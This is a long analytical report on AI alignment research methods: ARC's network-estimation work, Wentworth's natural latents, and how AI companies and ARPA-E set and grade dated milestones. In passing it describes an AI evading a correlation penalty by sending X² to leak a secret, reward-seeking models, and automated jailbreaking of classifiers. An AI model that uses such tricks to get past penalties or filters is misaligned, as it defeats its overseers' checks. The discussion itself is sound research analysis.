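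The first results were for artificial problems, such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a set of random geometric constraints. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented a larger result, for multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of neural network) with random weights. The algorithm approximates the distribution of each layer's outputs in turn, without running the network on any input. For a network with *n* neurons per layer, it reaches a given accuracy in time proportional to *n*/*ε*², compared with *n*²/*ε*² for sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They sometimes estimated, with an error under 30%, probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect.

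These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took more time to run than sampling, because ARC had made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. The algorithms also get worse as networks get deeper. ARC runs a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd in which entrants try to do better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and a compute budget that is enough, by a rough count, for about 65,000 ordinary runs. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

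ARC's experience is some evidence that a measurable target speeds up theory. ARC published the basic algorithm in 2022, but says it found the details that made the algorithm accurate only because it had set out to beat sampling. *Competing with sampling* describes conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest its author had seen since 2022. Both claims are the group's judgements of its own work, and the new problems may also have been easier.

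Networks with random weights were further from the final goal than some of ARC's earlier work, because they have learned nothing and so contain no deception to find. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* had tested ways to estimate how often transformers, the type of network behind language models, would produce a particular rare output. According to the summary of a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, methods using the models' internals also beat plain sampling there, and the team then turned to simpler networks. ARC compares its result on random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if an estimator could keep its explanation up to date through each step of training, it would end with an explanation of the trained network. ARC expects updating the explanation to be much harder than the first step.

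### Explaining very small networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) shows how hard it is to understand even tiny trained networks. ARC released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks, as a test for attempts to understand neural networks completely. In the family ARC has studied most, each network reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second-largest.

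| Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

The smallest network has two neurons. In a version that ARC built by hand, the network reads *x*₀ and then *x*₁, after which one neuron holds *x*₁ − *x*₀ if that is positive and the other holds *x*₀ − *x*₁ if that is positive. Whichever neuron is active shows which number is smaller, so this version is always right. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but in the cases that matter it weights the two numbers slightly differently, by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when they are almost equal. From the size of this mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

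An explanation passes ARC's test if it predicts how accurate the network is. ARC also has a stricter test, which adds up everything the explanation leaves to coincidence. For the smallest network, the total is about 40 bits, as surprising as 40 coin tosses all landing heads. More than half of that comes from the two weightings being nearly equal. ARC considers an explanation full if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the network, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

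ARC checked the small network one region of inputs at a time, but this doesn't work on the 432-parameter network because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC's researchers worked out what 5 of the larger network's 16 neurons do. Several of them track the largest number so far with one number left out. Using this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. They still don't count the trained network as explained, because most of its other neurons are densely connected and nobody can yet derive its 95.3% accuracy from the weights.

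ARC's challenge is to estimate that accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This is a high standard because ten thousand runs of this network take about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second, and estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if anyone matched this by reasoning from the weights. Since the release, volunteers have described more of the mechanism, partly by watching the network run, but ARC does not accept watching it run as a substitute for deriving its behaviour.

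By this standard, the sparse circuits that Gao and colleagues explained would be only partly understood. Their explanation of how a model closes brackets predicted when the model would fail, but not how often. ARC thinks researchers in ambitious interpretability have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC itself aims to develop an algorithm that can use explanations too long for any person to follow.

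Several parts of ARC's plan have no test as clear as AlgZoo. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher says that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a trained network's structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has made even less progress on mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. This was a central hope when Filan (2023) interviewed the ARC researcher Mark Xu about it. By 2026 nobody had managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and ARC had mostly set it aside.

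In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano explains why he came back to lead ARC. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He calls the plan falsifiable and says that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. MIRI's research from 2017 to 2020 had no public test of this kind.

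### Wentworth's defence of theory

John Wentworth has defended a longer programme since 2021 in a series of posts called *The Plan*. He wants to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction before settling on a way to align AI, because he expects the same questions to block many methods. As in his argument about iterative design, he doubts that trial and error will expose the failures that matter most.

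One of Wentworth's checks is whether a definition still works when something optimises against it. Suppose an AI must keep a number *X* secret, and its developers penalise any correlation between *X* and its messages. If *X* is distributed symmetrically around zero, the AI can send *X*², which is uncorrelated with *X* but reveals everything about it except its sign. A penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, would also apply to this message. Mutual information is one of Wentworth's models of a good definition, and he hopes to find similar definitions for ideas such as "goal" and "concept".

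His work with David Lorell on natural latents is an attempt at the second. A concept Λ that summarises two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, is natural if it can be worked out from either set alone and the sets are independent once Λ is known. For example, if each set is a thousand tosses of the same coin, the coin's bias is roughly natural. If one mind uses Λ and another uses a different concept, Λ′, that also makes the sets independent, then given Λ′, anything calculated from the first set is independent of anything calculated from the second. Λ can be calculated from either set, so given Λ′ it is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Λ′ therefore fixes the value of Λ, and the second mind already has the information it needs to understand the first mind's concept.

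The proof is short enough for anyone to check, but it doesn't show that human concepts or the contents of a neural network meet its conditions. They would rarely meet them exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell have also worked on versions that tolerate small errors. The theory predicts that different systems which learn about the same world will share the concepts that meet the conditions, and researchers can look for these shared concepts in trained networks. Finding them in many unrelated networks would be good evidence for the programme. A failed search would be harder to interpret, since the tools for reading networks might be at fault.

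### Criticism of theory without experiments

Nora Belrose argued against a pause in AI development in 2023. She wrote that the field had already done alignment research without capable models to test, and that this had produced little usable knowledge. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises her as arguing that a pause would make alignment research worse by forcing researchers to test their ideas on weak models.

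That report, which FAR AI published in 2024, is based on interviews with 17 safety experts about the state of the field. Different experts named different mistakes, including insularity, extreme messaging, neglect of policy and closeness to the leading AI companies. The most common complaint, from nine of them, was too much reliance on abstract argument. Most of this criticism concerned the case for believing that AI is dangerous. Only four applied it to research, and they mainly criticised past work. Two objected to MIRI's use of idealised models of agency. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected current theory, including Wentworth's, to be no more useful than earlier theory.

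The sample was small and unrepresentative, and it included nobody from MIRI because none of the staff the interviewer approached were available. Evan Hubinger, who does experimental work at Anthropic, answered in their place. He thinks theory was MIRI's best option when it did most of its theoretical work, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He defends that choice without claiming that it produced much, and he thinks the best work is now all empirical.

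Ajeya Cotra's criticism of MIRI's secrecy is harder to answer on those grounds, because theorists could have published without any models to test. She argued that private research misses corrections from people with other perspectives, and that a group with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. MIRI kept its research private because it feared helping others build dangerous AI, but even if that fear was justified, secrecy removed one of the few checks on theoretical work.

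Theorists can also point to predictions that have held up. Christiano wrote in a 2016 essay, before transformers existed, that a large neural network with some form of memory and attention might match fast human thinking, and that reinforcement learning might train it to do so. He considers the essay a good description of AI in 2026. Jamie Bernardi, by contrast, said in an interview with FAR AI that the field had expected an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, but that modern systems get most of their ability from huge amounts of data. Theorists made many forecasts, so a few successes or failures picked out afterwards are weak evidence of how reliable the forecasts were.

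A dispute about reward shows why the wording of a prediction matters. Alex Turner told FAR AI's interviewer that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was wrong to treat the pursuit of reward as an inherent property of systems trained by reinforcement learning, though he allowed that some of them might pursue it. Christiano now says that recent evidence has made reward-seeking models look more likely. That supports the theoretical worry about reward-seeking, but not the claim that it is inevitable, which Turner disputed.

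Christiano replies to Hubinger that experiments on current methods could leave everyone unprepared. He estimates a 20–30% chance that all existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Researchers would then have months or years, probably not decades, to find something new while dealing with a series of other urgent problems. He doesn't expect the breakdown to teach them much, so he would rather do some of the thinking now. But he also says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He now thinks work on it should make up the large majority of alignment research, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

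## Dated milestones set by laboratories and funders

Christiano estimated that ARC could find out within 6 to 12 months if its plan fails, so outsiders know when to check back. To make a milestone checkable, the people who set it also need to state what result others could observe, what threshold separates success from failure, who will judge, and what will happen if they miss. For example, an interpretability team could promise that by 1 June its method will find at least eight of ten flaws that an outside group has hidden in ten models. The outside group would judge the results, and the team would drop the method if it found fewer than eight.

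Omitting any of these makes failure easier to deny or ignore. Without a threshold, the team could call three flaws a promising start, and without a date it would never have to admit failure. If it marked its own work, it could count a half-described flaw as found. And if nothing depended on the outcome, the team could miss the target and carry on.

The table applies these criteria to goals from OpenAI and Anthropic, to a list of goals by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, and to the project milestones of ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds high-risk energy research. "None" means nobody stated one in advance.

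| Milestone | Observable result | Threshold | Date | Judge | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Superalignment | Core problems solved | None | July 2027 | The research community | None |
| OpenAI: research intern | AI does research tasks of a few days | None | September 2026 | None | None |
| OpenAI: automated researcher | Descriptions vary | None | March 2028 | None | None |
| Amodei: interpretability | Problems found in models | "Most" | 2027 | None | None |
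| Anthropic: red-teaming | Jailbreaks found | Match bug-bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic: Claude's Constitution | Audits and reports | Few | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic | None |
| Bowman: *The Checklist* | Varies by goal | Few | Tied to AI capability | None | A pause, in some cases |
| ARPA-E: project milestones | Technical results | Agreed at the start | Agreed at the start | Programme director | Agency may change or end the project |

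### OpenAI's deadlines

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning AI much smarter than people, and acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the plan was to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

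OpenAI did not list the core challenges or explain how anyone would recognise a solution. It said only, in a footnote, that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. But that community has no procedure for deciding this, and researchers who disagree as much as Ngo and Shah do might never agree.

The company also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. This promise was easier to check, at least from inside OpenAI. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power. Sutskever and Leike left in 2024, and OpenAI then restructured the team, according to the Longterm Wiki. A public account of the computing power would have revealed trouble years before the deadline, which has still not passed.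 A severe shortage of resources is an early sign that research may not be succeeding, although having enough doesn't show that it is.

In October 2025, OpenAI set two new deadlines, for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reported chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company might "totally fail". By March 2026, OpenAI had defined the intern more clearly, before the results were known. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described it as a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

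OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but the agents may not account for all of the increase, because much more computing power was available.

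Success rates on tasks that researchers gave to agents are more relevant, and generally rose between January and July. But an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the ones it was uncertain about. If an agent's failures are harder to recognise than its successes, leaving out uncertain outcomes inflates the success rate. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, presumably favouring ones they thought an agent could do. Among successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. That is consistent with the definition's requirement that agents work "under human direction", but such tasks would take a person at most one working day, not a few days.

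None of this shows that OpenAI's claim is false. The company never said what share of tasks the intern had to complete or how much help it could have, so outsiders have no standard for judging the results. Altman had also said the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, but the September announcement doesn't give a number.

The 2028 goal is even vaguer. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI's September announcement describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. One system could fit all three descriptions, but a system that needed people to choose its questions would fit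 only some of them. OpenAI still has time to clarify which it means and publish a threshold for success.

### Capability and safety milestones

The research intern is a capability milestone. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, but says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and can't assume safety research will keep pace. The researcher that Superalignment planned had to be as capable as a human expert and also trustworthy.

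Capability is usually easier to check than safety because a few good demonstrations can show that a system can do something. For safety, researchers often have to show that a system won't do something, possibly in situations they can't test. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330, at 95% confidence, and this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. A company that reaches a capability milestone early may also leave itself less time to reach the safety milestones that should come first.

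In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. "Most" seems to be a threshold, but nobody can calculate what share of a commercial model's problems a method has found without knowing how many it has, and nobody knows that. Researchers could calculate the share for model organisms, whose flaws are planted, though these may be easier to find than natural ones. The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year.

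In October 2026 Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards. This shows that the company uses these methods routinely, but not what share of problems they catch. The Sonnet 4.5 audit comes closer to Amodei's goal, because steering exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, but it was one case and its interpretation is uncertain. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had said it would aim for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and was moderately confident it would succeed. It didn't say in its October update whether it had.

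### How Anthropic graded its roadmap

That aim was part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that the company first set in February 2026. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will push its departments to work together on them. The company records every change, and *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of goals it has finished, altered or dropped. Readers can compare what the company promised with how it later graded itself, which they can't easily do with OpenAI's goals.

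| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed by 2 April |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed 29 March |
| Policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None stated | Completed by 8 July |
| First results from two security projects | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | None stated | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September |
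| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Retired 19 October |
| Outperform the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October 2026 |

The bug-bounty goal was the easiest to check. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It aimed to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. It then tested an automated system on eight questions from the bounty against three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. In all 24 combinations, the system did at least as well as the best human submission, and in 23 it did better. The system took a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

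The comparison was demanding because the outsiders had a financial reason to do well. The 24 results aren't independent, though, since the same eight questions appear three times. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. It has promised a more detailed account.

One of the two security projects was to explore how Anthropic's main work would run under extreme security, including on computers cut off from outside networks. Anthropic had promised an inventory of the necessary components, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. It made the inventory and, beyond what it had promised, built prototypes to measure the lost productivity, but it did little on physical security, which was supposed to be part of the wider project. The second project was to prototype "provable inference", a way to prove which model had produced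 an output. Anthropic built a prototype that checks outputs against a particular set of model weights, and now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks proof is only one way to get enough assurance. The change may be sensible, but it allows evidence weaker than proof to count as success.

The goal about Claude's Constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave, had a more mixed result. Anthropic published the document and carried out alignment assessments, but it tested its alignment arguments with model organisms less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking its training data against the Constitution because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Finding nothing new could mean that the data had no other violations or that the checks were too weak to detect them. Anthropic could tell which by planting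 a few violations and seeing whether the checks caught them, but it doesn't report doing so.

Anthropic retired this goal 18 days after its target date and is considering which goals would be most effective for alignment. The October roadmap therefore has dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none under the heading of alignment. Anthropic still promises to keep the public Constitution up to date.

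### Goals worked out from success

In *The Checklist* (2024), Bowman imagines a future in which the arrival of broadly superhuman AI goes well and works backward to what a developer like Anthropic would have to accomplish first. The list is his best guess, not a company commitment. He divides the work into three periods. In the first, developers prepare for AI that could replace people in any job done remotely. In the second, they use such AI to speed up safety research. By the third, when AI is broadly superhuman, he thinks they will need to have already solved the main safety problems, because they would be unlikely to recover from major mistakes.

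Bowman gives no calendar dates, although he assumes that AI able to replace remote workers will probably arrive this decade if it is possible. He ties many goals to capability instead. For example, he wants strong tests for the next of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which rank the protections a model needs, to be ready by the time models reach the level before it. This makes sense for safety because the danger depends on what the systems can do, and a calendar deadline could be too late if AI advanced faster than expected. But it also requires reliable measures of capability to determine when a goal is due.

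Some of his goals are still hard to check. For example, he wants interpretability good enough to give strong assurances about a model, but doesn't say how strong. To make such goals more concrete, he suggests drafting a few safety cases (reports giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances) and judging research by how likely it is to contribute to one. He also warns that setting overly detailed goals too early can commit a company to busywork.

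Bowman's list also relies on Anthropic's policy at the time, under which the company would pause the deployment or further scaling of its models if it could not show that its safeguards had dealt with a serious risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the 2026 version as containing almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and describes the roadmap's entries as "public goals", not commitments. He is right about the roadmap in the sense that Anthropic says it will report whether it meets the goals, but doesn't say what it would stop doing if it missed them.

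### How ARPA-E uses milestones

A funder can attach consequences to milestones more easily than a company can, because it controls a project's money without doing the work itself. At ARPA-E, the project team and a programme director agree on technical milestones before the research begins, and the team reports on them every three months. In *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024), a briefing for new projects, the agency tells teams to supply data showing that they have met their milestones: "don't just say that you did". Each team assesses itself first, and the agency then gives its own rating, which it warns will not always match.

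Green means that the milestone is complete and every requirement has been met. Yellow means that the team will probably still meet the milestone, or that the agency has doubts about whether it already has. Red means that the result was significantly worse than required, or that the work is incomplete and well behind schedule. The law that created ARPA-E requires programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations (National Academies, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017).

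For that assessment, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed records from the agency's first six years. Programme directors rated projects green overall in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The ratings changed from one quarter to the next as follows.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
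| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red-rated project that continued therefore had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter. Automatically ending every project after two red quarters would have stopped some that later recovered and ran their full term. ARPA-E left the decision to people and ended 25 of 440 projects early, 22 of which were rated red at the end.

The agency changed projects much more often than it ended them. At least 45% had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any milestone change was probably higher because the database did not count changes to an existing milestone's target or date. When a team missed a milestone, the programme director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target or postpone or drop the milestone. The director might also make later milestones harder if a team met one that seemed too easy. On average, projects gained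 half a year and $0.2 million. The average award was $2.3 million.

A later paper, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), treats these powers as options to abandon, shrink or expand a project, which are valuable for the same reason as being able to stop early. It finds that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up about the same size. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, which fits the idea that staff could recognise weak projects. But the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work, and nobody knows what those projects would have produced without them.

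Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive when the funder also accepts a lot of risk at the start. ARPA-E accepted such risk, and the National Academies calculated that 49% of its projects would not have been funded if the agency had simply picked those with the highest reviewer scores. A cautious funder that used milestones only to cut weak projects might get much less from them.

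ARPA-E's programme directors aren't entirely neutral judges of a project, since they may have chosen it and helped to set its milestones. But 70% of projects changed directors at least once, so many had a later judge with less reason to defend the original choice. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the agency's methods suit research with a practical mission on early-stage technologies, in areas where the existing system of innovation works poorly. AI safety arguably fits that description, but its researchers have more need of proxy tasks than energy researchers, who can usually measure a prototype directly.

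### Self-grading and easy goals

Every company goal described here that has a grade received it from the company that set it. Companies have some good reasons for this, since outsiders may lack access to the models or to details of their security. But even slightly lenient grading can be misleading, especially for difficult goals. Suppose a company truly meets a share *p* of its goals, always recognises those successes, and also passes a share *f* of the goals it missed. The share of its reported successes that are real is then

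*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

If *f* is 0.3 and the goals are easy enough that the company meets 90% of them, 97% of its reported successes are real. If the goals are hard and it meets only 20%, the figure falls to 45%. So an independent judge is most useful when a company claims to have met a hard goal. Bowman proposes testing a safety policy by imagining that another developer adopts it and puts someone in charge of it who thinks AGI safety concerns are mostly nonsense. A good policy should still lead that developer to behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. The same test works for milestones, since someone who doesn't care about the goal behind a good milestone should find it hard to pass without real progress.

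Companies can also avoid failure by choosing goals they are almost certain to meet. Anthropic was highly confident that it would write its report on data retention and start its security projects, and it did both more or less on time. These successes reveal little about whether the company can solve hard problems, though stating its confidence in advance was honest and lets readers discount easy goals. Some goals are nearly impossible to fail. After the data-retention report, Anthropic promised either to set a new goal or to announce that it wouldn't, and it chose the second. It has also promised to publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain why not. Such deadlines can usefully force a company to decide, but they don't measure progress on safety.

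### Revising a goal honestly

Researchers are often right to change a goal, because they learn things they couldn't have known when they set it. Continuing to work toward a target that no longer matters wastes time for the sake of a good record. ARPA-E treats revision as a normal part of managing research. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also changed the scope of its Safeguarded AI programme, set up to develop mathematical guarantees of AI safety, though a change of scope alone doesn't show failure or good judgement.

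Readers can judge whether a revised goal reflects learning or an excuse by looking at when and why it changed. A revision is more credible if researchers announce it before they know whether they will meet the original goal, and explain what they learned that would have led them to set a different one. If they simply ran out of time, they should report that they missed the goal rather than rewrite it. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out.

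By this standard, some of Anthropic's changes are easier to defend than others. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the inventory for its high-security project was due, it moved the deadline to 30 September, partly because it wanted the same people and resources for other security work. That could be a good decision, but it reflects the company's priorities rather than anything it learned about the original goal. Anthropic also said it had learned something from the project, because early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

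In July, Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public Constitution. It had promised to publish changes within 90 days of adopting them internally, and now promises to publish them within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the change also loosens the deadline, since the company could adopt a new text months before deploying such a model.

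The direction of revisions over several years is harder to explain away than any single change. A team that is learning should sometimes find that a goal was too easy and raise it, as ARPA-E's programme directors do. If a company's goals almost always become easier, later or vaguer, that suggests the company is adjusting them to fit its results. Anthropic's roadmap is too new for this test, although in October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres. Readers can apply the test only where the original wording remains public, and they should count a goal replaced after its deadline as missed, even if the new goal is better.

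## Evidence from other fields on feedback and the pace of research

Google DeepMind's team believes that research with feedback loops progresses faster for the same effort. The best way to test this would be to randomly assign research groups to learn their results quickly or slowly, then compare what they achieve. The evidence from other fields is less direct. It includes a mathematical model of trial and error, accounts of how whole fields advanced, a comparison of two ways to fund biologists, and an experiment in which people ran an imaginary lemonade stand.

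### Why more attempts should bring more progress

The cost of making a product often falls in a regular way as manufacturers gain experience. Typically, each doubling of the total number produced cuts the cost per unit by 20%. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers a simple model of why this happens.

In the model, a technology has many components, each with its own cost. An inventor picks one at random and replaces it, which also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. Each attempt changes the costs of *d* components in all, and the new costs are random. The inventor keeps the change if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise discards it.

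Take a single component whose cost lies between 0 and 1, with every new cost in that range equally likely. If its present cost is *c*, an attempt has probability *c* of finding a lower cost, and the average improvement is then *c*/2. The expected fall per attempt is therefore *c*²/2, which shrinks quickly as the component gets cheaper. When several components have to change together, success is rarer still. If each component already costs 0.1, an attempt on one independent component succeeds 1 time in 10, but an attempt that changes three at once succeeds about 1 time in 220. In general, the probability of success is proportional to *c*ᵈ and the size of the improvement to *c*, so the expected fall is proportional to *c*ᵈ⁺¹. After many attempts, this gives

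*c* ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*)),

where *t* is the number of attempts and *γ* measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. In the example, *γ* is 1.

Time in the formula is measured in attempts rather than weeks. If attempts are made one after another and each takes *τ* weeks, the inventor makes *T*/*τ* attempts in *T* weeks. Halving *τ* therefore halves the time needed to reach any given cost, but how much the cost falls in a fixed time depends on *γd*.

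| *γd* | Cost after doubling the number of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of before | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times |
| 5 | 87% | 32 times |

When *γd* is 3, a team that works twice as fast ends up with a cost only about a fifth lower. It might gain more by redesigning the technology so that changing one part doesn't affect the others. Similarly, a research team could gain more by dividing its problem into parts it can test separately than by speeding up each test.

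When some components have more connections than others, the hardest component to improve sets the long-run pace of improvement. A design with one such bottleneck improves erratically, with long flat periods and occasional large drops in cost. In the model, a long period without progress can therefore result from the design, even if the inventor is doing nothing wrong.

The model supports a narrower claim than DeepMind's. Shorter cycles bring faster progress in calendar time, but they don't make each attempt more productive. With one component, the best of 100 random attempts is equally good on average whether the inventor makes them one after another or all at once. Faster feedback saves effort only if each result helps the inventor choose a better next attempt, which random search rules out. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than their random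 one.

The inventor in the model also has an ideal feedback loop, since each attempt immediately produces a noise-free result that measures exactly what matters. If the test measured only half of the total cost, no number of quick attempts would reliably reduce the other half.

McNerney and colleagues did not test their main prediction, that more connected designs improve more slowly. The attempts behind a real technology are hard to count, so researchers have to use substitutes such as total production or spending. It is also hard to measure *γ* separately. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this model and similar ones for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. That could be a serious omission, because a scientific discovery can allow designs that nobody would reach by varying the old components.

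### Shared tasks with public scores

In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed US research on machine translation. He saw "glamour and deceit" in the field, with researchers admiring impressive theories that did not translate anything well. Funding for machine translation almost disappeared for decades.

The linguist Mark Liberman credits the revival of funding in 1986 to Charles Wayne, a manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, who made objective evaluation central to the research. In what Liberman calls the common task framework, competitors receive the same public training data and work on the same well-defined task, and a referee automatically scores their systems on unseen data. An IBM team under Fred Jelinek used an early version of this approach to make progress on translation, using Canadian government documents available in both English and French.

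Liberman says error rates under this system typically fall by a fixed percentage each year, until they approach a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. Most of the progress comes from small improvements, and researchers may celebrate a gain of 1%. In McNerney and colleagues' model, a steady percentage fall each year would require the number of attempts to grow exponentially. A public contest could help produce such growth by attracting more competitors, though Liberman's summary doesn't establish that this happened.

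In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to sharing data, sharing code that others can run, and competing on challenge problems with public scores. Where all three practices are routine, a researcher can repeat or modify another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. He thinks progress is notably slower in fields that lack even one of them, and that any computational field would advance faster if it adopted all three.

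Donoho even doubts that deep learning was essential. It became dominant after winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, but he argues that researchers would have made similar improvements to another method if it had won and attracted the same investment. This claim is counterfactual, and his own account also includes other explanations for the speed of progress. He estimates that the world's computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones became common, and he describes enormous spending by companies on researchers and equipment.

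Problems with public scores, like those that give quick feedback, may be easier to begin with, because automatic scoring requires a measurable goal. Suppose that half of all problems are easy and improve by 10% a year, while the rest are hard and improve by 2%, whatever methods people use. Suppose also that 80% of the easy problems have a public score but only 20% of the hard ones do. Scored problems will then improve by an average of 8.4% a year and unscored ones by 3.6%. An observer could conclude that scoring more than doubles the rate of progress, although it has no effect in this example.

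Because of this selection problem, the fact that machine learning has done best in fields with shared tasks proves little. The history of machine translation is better evidence, since the same problem went from stagnation to steady progress. But in the years between, funding was scarce, computers improved greatly, and researchers obtained large collections of machine-readable translated text. Donoho argues mainly from examples, but someone could separate the effect of scoring from these other changes by studying many fields of similar difficulty that adopted scoring at different times and checking whether progress in each sped up soon afterward.

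Whether or not it speeds up research, public scoring makes it hard for competitors to fool themselves or their funders about how well a method performs, because they never see the test data. ARC's contest for estimating the outputs of neural networks gives theorists this check. But a score is informative only about what it measures. Netflix ran a $1 million contest to predict how its customers would rate films, then never used the winning algorithm. Sparse autoencoder researchers also had numerical scores, but the DeepMind team learned little from improving them.

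### Funders that wait for results

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a biologist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. The NIH gave him the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it, knowing that his funding would end if he had no strong results in time. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the new review began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

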